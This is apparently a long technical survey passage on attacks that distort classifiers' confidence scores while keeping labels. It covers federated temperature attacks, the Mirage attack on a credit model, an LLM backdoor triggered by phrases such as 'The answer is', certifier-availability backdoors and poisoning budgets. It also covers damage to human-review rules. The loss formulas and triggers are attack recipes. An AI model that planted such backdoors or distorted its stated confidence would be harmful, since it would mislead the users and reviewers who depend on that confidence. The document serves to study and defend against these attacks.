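The clearest result is overconfidence on CIFAR-10, where the ECE rose from 1.56 to 13.46 while accuracy fell by less than one point, about the size of the variation between seeds. Intermediate temperatures of 2, 3 and 4 gave ECEs of 6.01, 9.08 and 11.66, so the attacker could adjust the distortion fairly smoothly. Accuracy curves at different temperatures almost overlapped throughout training, but the signed ECE curves separated. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Lee and colleagues varied how unevenly the classes were spread across clients.

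The predicted asymmetry appears on MNIST. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.2 barely changed the signed ECE, which went from +4.75 to +5.28. Raising it from 2 to 5 took the signed ECE from −0.56 to −5.01.

An attack can also improve calibration if the clean model is miscalibrated in the opposite direction. The clean MNIST model was slightly underconfident, so dishonest clients training at $T = 2$ cut its ECE from 3.11 to 0.85. Temperatures below 1 were meant to cause underconfidence, but the clean CIFAR-100 model was so overconfident that all of them reduced its ECE, to as little as 7.93 at $T = 0.25$. Log loss improved there too, from 2.71 to 2.61.

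At $T = 0.2$ on CIFAR-100, the attacker could not reliably control even the direction of the miscalibration. The signed ECE averaged −2.93, with a standard deviation of 13.94. The model trained with the first seed was underconfident by 22.3 points, so the other four runs must have been overconfident by about 9 points on average. The curvature bound allows for this kind of instability at low temperatures.

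On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell noticeably once the temperature $T$ passed about 10. Lee and colleagues suggest that dividing by such a large number makes the probabilities nearly uniform and weakens the training signal. The gradient formula suggests a different explanation. With ten nearly equal probabilities and the adjusted learning rate, a dishonest client pushes the recorded class with a strength of about 0.9 on every image, even those the model already classifies confidently, so the hard images lose their extra weight. However, Agarwala and colleagues got strong performance at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 when everything trained at the same temperature and they tuned the learning rate.

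### How many clients have to be dishonest

Lee and colleagues varied the share of dishonest participants from 10% to 40%, and accuracy hardly changed. At 10%, the signed ECE already differed visibly from the clean value. At 40%, it was off by roughly 18 to 19 points in either direction.

These results fit the balance equation for underconfidence. On CIFAR-10, where the clean model's average confidence is 69.4%, the equation gives a maximum drop of 11 points when 13 of 50 clients are dishonest and 20 points when 40% are. The observed drops were about 9 points and 18 to 19 points. The fit is worse for overconfidence. On CIFAR-100, average confidence rose by 24 points at $T = 5$, but the equation gives a maximum rise of 18.

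Real attackers would probably control a far smaller share of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit at about 0.01% for attackers who manipulate training on phones, because they have to break into each device. Gboard has around a billion installations, so a 25% share would mean 250 million phones. By the balance equation, a 0.01% share could shift confidence by at most 0.01 percentage points. Even if the equation underestimated the effect tenfold, the shift would be too small to notice. An attacker could try to compensate by greatly enlarging the updates, but these would be easier to spot, and Lee and colleagues' attack depends on looking normal.

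The attack is more plausible when the clients are organisations. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe such systems as having up to 100 clients, such as banks or hospitals, all of which take part in every round. In a system of ten hospitals, one dishonest member makes up 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely in such systems because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. That is a good reason to discount outside hackers, but a weaker reason to discount a member, or a member's contractor, with something to gain from distorted confidence.

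Lee and colleagues' simulation has as many clients as a group of organisations but samples only a few per round, as a phone network would, so it matches neither situation. Thirteen of the 50 clients are dishonest and five clients are picked at random each round, so dishonest clients are in the majority in about one round in ten. Chen and colleagues found that several older poisoning attacks became less effective or visibly harmed accuracy under more practical conditions. They tested attacks on labels, so it remains open whether the same is true of an attack on confidence.

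### Weak models and changed labels

The models in these experiments were poor by current standards. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on only 36% of images even without an attack. Training was also short. In each of 100 rounds, five clients took five steps on batches of 64 images, for a total of 160,000 images, or about three passes through the 50,000 training images. It isn't clear how the attack would affect a network trained for much longer, which might fit its training data almost exactly and have confidence near 1 whatever the temperature.

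Low accuracy also leaves more room for overconfidence. The $1 - q$ limit on the ECE is 62 points for the attacked CIFAR-100 model and 9 for the MNIST one. For a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the limit is 5 points, so its ECE couldn't rise to the 38.19 seen on CIFAR-100.

The attack roughly preserves accuracy but changes some predicted labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 0.92 points at $T = 5$, so at least 92 of the 10,000 predicted test labels must have changed in an average run. As many as 64% could have changed on CIFAR-10, and all of them could have changed on CIFAR-100, where the models were weaker.

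Lee and colleagues compared the attacked models' logits with those of a clean model and found cosine similarities of at least 0.85, about the same as between two clean models. The attack may therefore change no more labels than ordinary retraining does, but this evidence is indirect because cosine similarity does not measure how many labels changed. The same limitation applies to their case studies on healthcare, driving and text generation, and to their tests of robust aggregation and recalibration.

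### Whether false data would be enough

A client who follows the training procedure but feeds it false data would need much less access than one who manipulates training directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that attackers of the first kind could control up to 0.1% of clients, ten times as many as the second kind. Lee and colleagues leave a data-only version of their temperature attack to future work, and suggest looking for data whose gradients match the attack's.

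Theory gives some reason to expect that dishonest participants could distort confidence by poisoning data alone. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that poisoned data can replace any attack on the submitted gradients in personalised federated learning, provided the system is formally guaranteed to learn correctly from enough data. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2024) reconstructed training examples from malicious gradients and reduced neural networks to random guessing with as little as 1% poisoned data. However, this was a worst-case setting, and destroying accuracy is a cruder goal than shifting confidence while preserving accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues also point out that some malicious updates do not correspond to any valid data.

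Under the label-frequency model, that limit would matter most for attacks that raise confidence. In the region where 88% of examples have label A and the model's confidence is 0.88, a client training at $T = 5$ pushes confidence up with a strength of 0.28. A client that trains normally but relabels all its other examples as A can manage only 0.12, because the share of A cannot exceed 100%. To lower confidence, training at $T = 0.2$ gives a push of 0.12, while relabelling A examples can give up to 0.88. A data-only attacker would therefore find it easier to cause underconfidence than overconfidence, while the opposite is true of the temperature attack.

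## Experiments in which the attacker trains the whole model

An attacker who runs the whole training process has full control of the model, unlike a dishonest participant in federated learning. They can write the desired confidence into the loss function and train until the model produces it. This attacker could be a contractor, a company that distributes trained models, or the organisation that will use the model. A study of language models and a study of image and tabular classifiers use nearly the same method. Both train the model to give all labels almost equal probabilities, with a slightly higher probability for the correct label.

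### A nearly uniform target

For an input with true label $y$ among $C$ classes, Rabanser and colleagues set the target probabilities

$$t_\varepsilon(\ell \mid x, y) = \begin{cases} \varepsilon + \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{if } \ell = y, \\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The bias $\varepsilon$ lies between 0, which makes all labels equally likely, and 1, which puts all the probability on the true label. With four classes and a bias of 0.1, every label gets a probability of 0.9/4 = 0.225, and the true label gets another 0.1, for a total of 0.325. A model that reaches this target predicts the right label with a confidence close to the minimum for four classes, which is 0.25.

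For the inputs under attack, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities and this target. If the attacker writes it as $\mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, p)$, its gradient with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - t_c$. If the model starts with 0.97 on the true label and 0.01 on each of the others, the gradient is 0.645 for the true label and −0.215 for each of the others, so training lowers the true label's logit and raises the others until the probabilities match the target.

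The bias has to reduce the true label's logit lead over the others from 4.6 at the start to 0.37 at the target. With a lead that small, a small error on a new input can change the predicted label.

Ambiguous inputs keep their most common label too. In a region where a share $\pi_c$ of the examples has label $c$, the average target for that label is

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{C} + \varepsilon\,\pi_c.$$

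If 90% of the examples have label A and 10% have label B, this gives 0.315 for A, 0.235 for B and 0.225 for each of the other two labels. This is the label-smoothing formula with $\alpha = 1-\varepsilon$, but the attack redistributes most of the probability instead of a small share, and only on chosen examples. Rabanser and colleagues write the divergence the other way round, as $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, t)$, which would only change the value for A from 0.315 to 0.314.

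### A hidden trigger in language models

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, used this kind of target to plant a backdoor in language models that answer multiple-choice questions. (They are a different team from the Zeng and colleagues who attacked out-of-distribution detection.) The attacker fine-tunes a published model and passes it on. The trigger flattens the probabilities of the answer options.

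The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p) - \log p_y.$$

The first term pulls the probabilities on triggered questions towards the uniform distribution $U$. The second is ordinary log loss, with the model's own answers from before the attack as the labels $y$. If both terms apply to a triggered question, the minimum is exactly the target $t_\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon = 1/(1+\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 9$ corresponds to a bias of 0.1. It is unclear from the paper whether the log loss covers triggered questions. If it doesn't, nothing in this formula keeps the model's original answer the most probable. According to an appendix, however, the code uses a target that already gives the right answer a slightly higher value than the others.

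Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned on 2,000 questions, 500 from each of four datasets, and put the trigger in half of them. The questions covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense and dialogue. Each had six options, including "I don't know" and "none of the above". The tests used a fifth dataset, on summarising documents. There were three types of trigger:

- The text trigger is a short fixed string just before the final "Answer:".
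- The syntactic trigger replaces "Answer:" with "The answer is".
- The style trigger is a Shakespearean rewrite, by GPT-4, of the instructions that precede the question.

Ordinary users could type "The answer is" by chance. An attacker who chose that trigger would not need to control the prompts, but the owner would also be more likely to find the backdoor by accident.

With the text trigger, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for three models and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. The table also includes Zeng and colleagues' results with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and with four-option medical exam questions. Each cell lists accuracy without the trigger, accuracy with it, and the attack's success rate.

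| Model | Test questions | Changed prompt | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.6% → 64.2%, 100% | 61.4% → 62.8%, 100% | 62.8% → 59.4%, 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.0% → 53.2%, 100% | 61.4% → 56.0%, 100% | 63.8% → 49.0%, 98.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 63.4%, 100% | 73.6% → 68.2%, 76.8% | 46.5% → 44.4%, 57.2% |
| Yi-34B | 73.8% → 76.8%, 97.2% | 73.8% → 72.6%, 95.6% | 60.9% → 57.3%, 93.5% |

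The success rate is a weak measure of damage. The attack counts as successful on a question if the trigger raises the entropy of the answer probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. A drop in confidence from 0.900 to 0.899 can therefore count as much as a drop to 0.25. A trigger that made small random changes to the probabilities would succeed on about half the questions.

Zeng and colleagues also test whether the conformal prediction set is larger than the original model's, and they report the lower of the two rates. This second test is stricter because the set has to gain at least one whole label. A rate of 100% means that every set grew, which rules out a trivial effect on those models. Mistral's 57.2% on medical questions is harder to interpret. At least that share of the sets grew, and entropy rose on at least that share of questions, but the rate does not measure how far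 confidence fell. The results table does not include average confidence, which would show this.

The attack also preserved answers less well than its description suggests. Accuracy on the test questions fell by 11.2 points for Mistral and 6.8 for Qwen2. On the medical questions, Qwen2 lost 14.8 points, so at least one answer in seven must have changed. The other two triggers changed accuracy by no more than 2 points on any model. So only some of these attacks are label-preserving, even in the loose sense. The target gives the right answer only a narrow lead, which would explain why a change of subject or format can change the model's answer.

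The attack is also restricted to multiple choice because it flattens the probabilities of a fixed list of options. Free text has no such list, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no agreed measure of uncertainty for it. Even with fixed options, the answer stays the same only if the system always picks the most probable one. Many language-model systems instead choose answers at random according to their probabilities. At the four-option target above, such a system would give the top answer only 32.5% of the time, and users would see the model become erratic.

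### Confidence that a model states in words

The models in that experiment are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and many users of current models never see option probabilities. When logits are unavailable, users can instead ask the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026, *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*).

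No later work appears to attack stated confidence during training without changing the answers. Biéchy and colleagues cite only three papers on manipulating a language model's apparent uncertainty, and just one of them, the 2024 backdoor, acts during training. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers stated confidence, but its attacks alter the prompt.

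An attack on a model's stated confidence looks feasible, and in one respect easier than an attack on softmax scores. With $C$ options, the top softmax probability can't fall below $1/C$, and as it approaches that limit, small changes can flip the label. Stated confidence has no such limit, since a model can give an answer and then say it is 5% sure. The stated number is also text, so an attacker could fine-tune the model on examples that pair a trigger with a correct answer and a low number. Someone who checked only the answers would find nothing wrong with this data.

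To change a model's stated confidence without changing its answers, the attacker would probably have to train on the confidence number itself. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence depends on the answer the model has committed to and is largely insensitive to whether that answer is correct. Backdoors that change answers fit this pattern. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested published backdoors that make models answer yes-or-no questions falsely when, for example, the user's message contains a female name. With that trigger, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be true on average.

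Stated confidence can also shift when the training data never mentions it. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 scenarios paired with unethical answers. They then asked it how likely its answers were to be true, and how firmly it could defend them if challenged. On questions where the model gave deceptive answers both before and after fine-tuning, its score for how firmly it could defend them rose by about 0.1 on each of two benchmarks, while its score for how likely they were to be true barely changed. An attack on stated confidence could therefore change the model's response to one wording of the question but not to another. This fine-tuning also changed which answers the model preferred, so it was not label-preserving.

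Distorting a model's confidence might take only a small amount of poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on poisoned data and found that success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples, whatever the size of the clean dataset. These backdoors changed what the models wrote, and the result may carry over to the confidence that models state in their text, but this needs to be tested.

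Any such experiment would need to compare the poisoned model with a clean model that has had the same tuning, because honest training already changes confidence a lot. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), instruction tuning, the standard step that turns a raw language model into an assistant, raised accuracy by an average of 3.7% across six models and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%. A buyer who compared a suspicious assistant with its base model would therefore find a large calibration gap even if nobody had tampered with the assistant.

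### Lowering confidence for a chosen group

In the Mirage attack, the dishonest party is the model's owner. No trigger is needed, because the owner picks a group of people or inputs by their ordinary features. Rabanser and colleagues first train a normal model on all the data and calibrate it with temperature scaling. They then fine-tune it with log loss on everyone outside the group and the divergence from $t_\varepsilon$ on everyone inside it:

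$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{1}[x \notin \mathcal{X}_{\text{unc}}]\,(-\log p_y) + \mathbb{1}[x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{unc}}]\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, t_\varepsilon)\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal{X}_{\text{unc}}$ is the targeted region.

One experiment uses a credit dataset in which the model predicts whether an applicant will repay. The attack targets applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who want a loan for home improvements. Suppose the hypothetical lender from the start of the report has a stated rule that staff review every application with confidence below 0.8. A 30-year-old with a score of 580 applies for a loan to renovate a kitchen. A model trained without the attack predicts repayment with a confidence of 0.9, so the application proceeds without staff review.

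Mirage uses a bias of 0.2 here. With two classes, the target for the right label is 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6. The formula for ambiguous inputs gives an applicant whose honest score was 0.9 a new score of 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, and one whose honest score was 0.6 a new score of 0.52. The model still predicts repayment for both, but everyone in the group now scores below 0.8 and must go through a burdensome review.

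The lender also keeps the information it hides from others, because anyone who knows the bias can recover the original 0.9 by computing (0.58 − 0.4)/0.2. In this idealised version, the ranking of applicants within the group also stays the same, so the lender can still tell which of them are good risks.

This group made up 194 of the 9,000 applicants in the evaluation data, or about 2.2%. The model classified roughly 94% of the group correctly both before and after the attack. The table gives the results for all five datasets. The target confidence is calculated from the bias and the number of classes because Rabanser and colleagues plot the scores without stating their averages.

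| Task | Targeted group | Share of data | Accuracy in group | Target confidence | Overall ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 3 classes | A rectangle inside one class | 5.3% | 100% → 100% | 0.43 | 0.033 → 0.091 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 20 broad classes | Willow trees | 1.0% | 92.0% → 92.2% | 0.19 | 0.066 → 0.182 |
| UTKFace portraits, 12 age bands | White men | 22.9% | 61.7% → 61.8% | 0.22 | 0.067 → 0.173 |
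| Credit, repayment or default | Young applicants with low scores, as above | 2.2% | 93.6% → 93.7% | 0.60 | 0.009 → 0.029 |
| Adult census data, income above or below $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.3% → 76.3% | 0.55 | 0.011 → 0.023 |

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points on every dataset. Stable accuracy within the targeted group is better evidence that the attack preserves labels, because that is where it pushes the labels' probabilities closest together. Even this shows only that labels are loosely preserved. Mirage kept accuracy much steadier than the language-model backdoor did. One likely reason is that Rabanser and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of data, while the language-model backdoor had to work on a new dataset.

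The 0.116 rise in ECE reported for the willow experiment is hard to explain. Willows are 1% of the images, and changing the confidence of 1% of inputs can change the ECE by at most 0.02, even if those inputs move to different bins. Fine-tuning may have distorted confidence on many other images, in which case the attack was less precise than intended. The calculation may also have weighted every bin equally instead of by size, which would exaggerate the effect of a small group.

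The choice of bias involves a trade-off. If it is zero, the labels in the group become guesses, as in the earlier CIFAR-100 example. Accuracy in the group also fell on the other datasets, from 94% to 51% on Credit and from 62% to 9% on UTKFace. If the bias is large, the group's confidence scores look like everyone else's and no threshold singles it out. Rabanser and colleagues measured the overlap between the two sets of scores, where 0 means complete separation. On UTKFace, it was 0.11 at a bias of 0.15, 0.56 at 0.5 and 0.91 at 0.8. A bias of 0.8 is nearly useless there because the model was right on only 57% of portraits and many unmanipulated predictions already had low confidence. Across the experiments, values between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well.

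Rabanser and colleagues also describe a target that spreads the uncertainty only over plausible alternatives. With four classes, a bias of 0.1 and one plausible alternative, the right label gets 0.55, the alternative gets 0.45 and the other two get 0. Confusing a willow with one other kind of plant looks more natural than confusing it equally with every other class, but this target raises the lowest possible confidence from 1/4 to 1/2.

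### A backdoor that makes a certifier abstain

Some systems abstain when a certifier can't verify a prediction, rather than when confidence is low. The certifier tries to prove that no change to an image's pixels up to a given size, the radius, could alter the predicted label. If the proof fails, the system hands the decision to a fallback, such as a person. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, made the proof fail whenever an image contains a small white square.

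The certifier computes a lower bound $\underline{o}_y$ on the predicted label's logit and an upper bound $\overline{o}_i$ on every other logit, valid for all permitted pixel changes. It succeeds if the lower bound is above all the upper bounds. An attacker who controls training adds a loss on triggered images that disappears only once this condition fails:

$$L_{\text{backdoor}} = \max\Bigl(0,\; \min_{i \ne y}\,(\underline{o}_y - \overline{o}_i)\Bigr).$$

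Other loss terms keep accuracy and certification high on clean images. In the basic version, accuracy on triggered images fell by about half. When Lorenz and colleagues added a term that rewards correct answers on triggered images, that accuracy stayed at 98.6% on the MNIST digits. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the share of triggered images that the certifier could prove safe dropped by 89 points to 7.8% at a radius of 0.03, and by 95 points to zero at 0.05.

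At a radius of 0.01, the certifier still succeeded on 95.7% of triggered images. The attack seems to work by moving the decision boundary close to the image without lowering the model's confidence in its label. An operator who watched only softmax scores might therefore see nothing unusual.

Lorenz and colleagues express the average cost of a prediction as the cost of the model plus the abstention rate times the cost of the fallback. They estimate that a person takes around a thousand times as long as a model. If cost is proportional to time, the drop at a radius of 0.03 raises the average cost of a triggered image from about 36 to 923 times the cost of a model prediction. For example, an attacker could overload an app store's reviewers by hiding the trigger in a widely used code library.

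The second version of the attack needs no control over training. The attacker adds triggered images with random labels, equal in number to 1% of the clean data. On MNIST with ordinary training, the share of triggered images certified at a radius of 0.02 fell from 88% to 16%, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 98%. But accuracy on triggered images fell to 29%, so this version changes predicted labels. The 95-point drop is attributed in the abstract to adding 1% poisoned data, but it comes from the version with the modified loss.

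### Changing the loss or changing the data

All these attacks manipulate the model during training, but only those that work through the training examples are data poisoning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction, recording for each attack whether the attacker trained the model or only provided data for someone else to train on.

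| Attack | What the attacker changes | Trigger at test time | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Fine-tuning data and loss | Yes | Partly |
| Rabanser and colleagues (Mirage) | Loss | No | No |
| Lorenz and colleagues, modified loss | Loss | Yes | No |
| Lorenz and colleagues, random labels | Training data | Yes | Yes |

The distinction affects who could carry out an attack, but the mechanisms are similar. If an attacker keeps each label in the targeted group with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise replaces it with one drawn at random from all $C$ classes, the expected log loss on those examples equals $\mathrm{KL}(t_\varepsilon \,\|\, p)$ up to a constant. Lorenz and colleagues' random labels are the case $\varepsilon = 0$, where accuracy on triggered images collapsed much as it did for Mirage without a bias.

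An outsider who could edit the lender's data might therefore try to imitate Mirage by flipping 40% of the labels in the targeted group. If the group makes up 2.2% of the training data, the poison budget is about 0.9%. Under the label-frequency model, confidence in the group would fall below 0.6 and the predictions would stay the same. But a network that fits its training data exactly might learn the flipped labels and give wrong answers to many people in the group, as happened with the relabelled cats in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment. Rabanser and colleagues also say that label flipping could have similar effects to Mirage but is harder to tune and may reduce accuracy.

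## Measured effects on abstention and deferral to humans

Distorted confidence scores do harm only through the decisions that depend on them, and expected calibration error (ECE) does not measure those decisions. How many errors reach users and how many cases reviewers must check also depend on the rule that uses the scores to select cases for review.

### The risk–coverage curve

Suppose an operator accepts every prediction with confidence $\hat{p}_i$ of at least $\tau$ and sends the rest to a person. For $n$ inputs with true labels $y_i$ and predicted labels $\hat{y}_i$,

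$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{p}_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \ne y_i]\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{p}_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{p}_i \ge \tau]}.$$

Coverage here is the share of predictions the operator accepts, which is unrelated to the coverage of a conformal prediction set. Selective risk is the error rate on the accepted predictions. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold varies. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10 that gets about 5% of all images wrong but only about 0.5% of the 80% it is most confident about.

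The area under this curve, or AURC, is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. It depends only on the order of the scores, so an attack that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. If the order carries no information, the expected selective risk equals the model's overall error rate at every coverage, and so does the expected AURC. An AURC above the error rate means the confidence ranking is worse than a random one.

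### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a diagnostic model handles 800 easy cases, of which it gets 98% right, and 200 hard ones, of which it gets 70% right. It makes 16 errors on the easy cases and 60 on the hard ones, so its accuracy is 92.4%. Doctors review every case with confidence below 0.90 and correct every error they see. An attacker changes the scores but none of the predicted labels:

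| Confidence scores | Cases reviewed | Errors that pass | Correct answers reviewed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 0.98, hard 0.70 (clean) | 200 | 16 | 140 | 0 |
| Easy 0.98, hard 0.95 | 0 | 76 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Easy 0.85, hard 0.70 | 1,000 | 0 | 924 | 0.104 |

Accuracy before review is 92.4% in all three rows. Raising the confidence scores of the hard cases lets nearly five times as many errors through, and lowering those of the easy cases gives the doctors five times as much review work.

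Suppose the hospital instead reviews the 200 cases with the lowest confidence, regardless of their scores. Raising the confidence of the hard cases to 0.95 doesn't change which cases doctors review, because the hard cases still rank below the easy ones at 0.98, and 16 errors get through. Lowering the easy cases to 0.85 also has no effect, because the ranking stays the same.

The attacker has to change the ranking. If they raise the hard cases to 0.99, the doctors review 200 easy cases, catch about 4 errors and miss the other 72. Picking 200 cases at random would do better, letting about 61 errors pass. Yet the ECE is 0.058, hardly different from the 0.05 of the harmless change to 0.95. The difference is obvious in the selective risk:

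| Coverage | Hard cases ranked lowest | Easy cases ranked lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 13.2% |
| 80% | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

The AURC is about 0.026 with the hard cases ranked lowest and 0.166 with the easy ones lowest.

With a fixed number of reviews, half the hard cases would get no review on a day with 400 of them, and about 60 errors would pass in that half alone. A threshold would send more cases to review on such a day, but it leaves the system open to attacks that only rescale the scores.

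Real reviewers also make mistakes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly identified as healthy, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The study compared times of day, not workloads, but it suggests that many needless reviews could reduce accuracy as well as waste time. Reviewers who see the model's score may also be affected by its confident errors. In user studies by Dhuliawala and others (2023), cited by Obadinma and colleagues, a few confidently wrong predictions were enough to damage people's trust in a system and their performance with it.

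### Attacks that reverse the ranking

The most detailed measurements of how distorted confidence harms abstention come from attacks on test images. These attacks adjust each input separately, which someone who poisons training data cannot do. The results therefore show how much harm distorted confidence can cause, but not whether poisoning can cause that harm.

Galil and El-Yaniv call their method ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation. In the black-box version, the attacker knows the true labels, but the only output it sees from the target model is the predicted labels. It uses ten separate ResNet50 networks to work out how to change each image. Galil and El-Yaniv tested this version on five classifiers, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The table gives the AURC as a percentage for two limits on how much each pixel can change, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

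| Target model | Error rate | AURC, no attack | AURC, limit 0.005 | AURC, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 22.9% | 6.7% | 21.0% | 36.0% |
| VGG16 | 26.5% | 8.1% | 20.8% | 29.8% |

The attack left the error rates unchanged. At the larger limit on pixel changes, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) was above the error rate for all five models, so users would have done better to abstain at random than to rely on the models' confidence. At the smaller limit, which is little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, this was true only of ResNet50, probably because the attacker's own networks were also ResNet50s. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would need larger changes.

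The attack did more damage with smaller changes when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The figure of about 20% wrong answers among EfficientNet's most confident predictions comes from Galil and El-Yaniv's introduction. It conflicts with their caption to the risk–coverage curve, according to which an operator who accepts only the most confident 20% of predictions gets almost only wrong answers. The caption is probably correct, since they also compare the damage to the worst possible curve, on which the most confident 22% of predictions are all wrong.

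They also attacked SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain. A separate output, the selector, accepts or rejects each prediction. The attacker knew the model and could change each pixel by up to 0.005. The table gives the selective risk on CIFAR-10 at each model's normal coverage.

| Network inside SelectiveNet | Coverage | Error rate without abstaining | Selective risk, no attack | Attack on the selector | Attack on softmax |
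|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 64.8% | 5.17% | 0.12% | 7.47% | 7.96% |
| VGG16 | 77.8% | 6.46% | 0.67% | 7.72% | 8.29% |

After either attack, the answers that SelectiveNet accepted were wrong more often than its answers overall. If it had accepted every error, the selective risk would have been 7.98% for ResNet18 and 8.30% for VGG16, so the selector accepted almost all of the errors after the softmax attack. Moving the abstention decision to a separate output gave no protection here. The selector and the softmax scores are computed from the same internal features, and changes that affected one also affected the other. A training-time attack on softmax confidence might also affect the selector in this way, but Galil and El-Yaniv did not test this.

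### Similar calibration errors, different harm

Obadinma and colleagues also altered test images without changing predicted labels, but they measured calibration instead of abstention. They compared four types of attack:

- The underconfidence attack lowers confidence on every image.
- The overconfidence attack raises it on every image.
- The maximum miscalibration attack raises it on wrong answers and lowers it on right ones, so it also needs the true labels.
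- The random confidence attack draws a random target for each image and moves the score towards it.

The table gives their black-box results for ResNet-50, which was 88.1% accurate on CIFAR-100 and 97.2% accurate on a set of German traffic signs.

| Attack | CIFAR-100: average confidence | CIFAR-100: ECE | Traffic signs: average confidence | Traffic signs: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.980 | 0.019 |
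| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.591 | 0.396 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.998 | 0.029 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.419 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.599 | 0.399 |

The average confidence puts bounds on the share of images that would go to human review if the threshold were 0.90. After the overconfidence attack on CIFAR-100, at most 4% of scores can be below 0.90, since a larger share would pull the average below 0.996. The model gets 11.9% of images wrong, so at least 66% of its errors would not be reviewed. After the underconfidence attack, at least 48% of the images would need review, as would at least 34% of the traffic signs, even though the model classifies 97% of the signs correctly.

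The overconfidence attack has by far the lowest ECE of the four, but it most directly lets errors through a fixed threshold. The other three have similar ECEs on CIFAR-100, from 0.54 to 0.61, but would have very different effects on an operator who reviews a fixed number of cases. Lowering every score may leave much of the ranking intact. Fully random scores would make the choice of cases no better than chance, and maximum miscalibration would direct reviewers towards cases the model classified correctly.

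Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images with a starting confidence of about 0.90, the attacker needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower it by 0.10 and 36.5 to raise it by that much. For a vision transformer, a different type of network, the averages were 20 and 884. Softmax explains at least part of this difference. In a two-class model, lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 requires changing the gap between the logits by 0.8, while raising it to 0.99 requires a change of 2.4. Needless reviews are therefore easier to cause than missed errors, at least for an attacker who works on one input at a time.

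### Case studies with poisoned training

The arrhythmia experiment by Lee and colleagues is the main measurement of how a training-time attack affects a review rule. They trained a small convolutional network for 20 rounds of federated learning, with a quarter of the participants dishonest and training at an altered temperature. The paper gives the number of participants as 10 in one passage and 20 in another. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, training at a temperature of 5 raised the number of wrong predictions that skipped review from 250 to 1,812 (7.2 times as many). Training at 0.2 raised the number of correct predictions sent for review from 1,647 to 8,465 (5.1 times as many).

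Lee and colleagues summarise this as up to 7.2 times as many "missed critical cases" or unnecessary reviews, but the 7.2 figure applies only to missed checks. Missed checks include every kind of error, such as a normal heartbeat that the model confidently calls abnormal, so the 1,812 cases are not all undetected arrhythmias.

Lee and colleagues do not report whether both models made the same number of errors. If the totals were equal, the clean model must have made at least 1,812 errors and sent all but 250 of them, or at least 86%, for review. The threshold would then have been useful before the attack.

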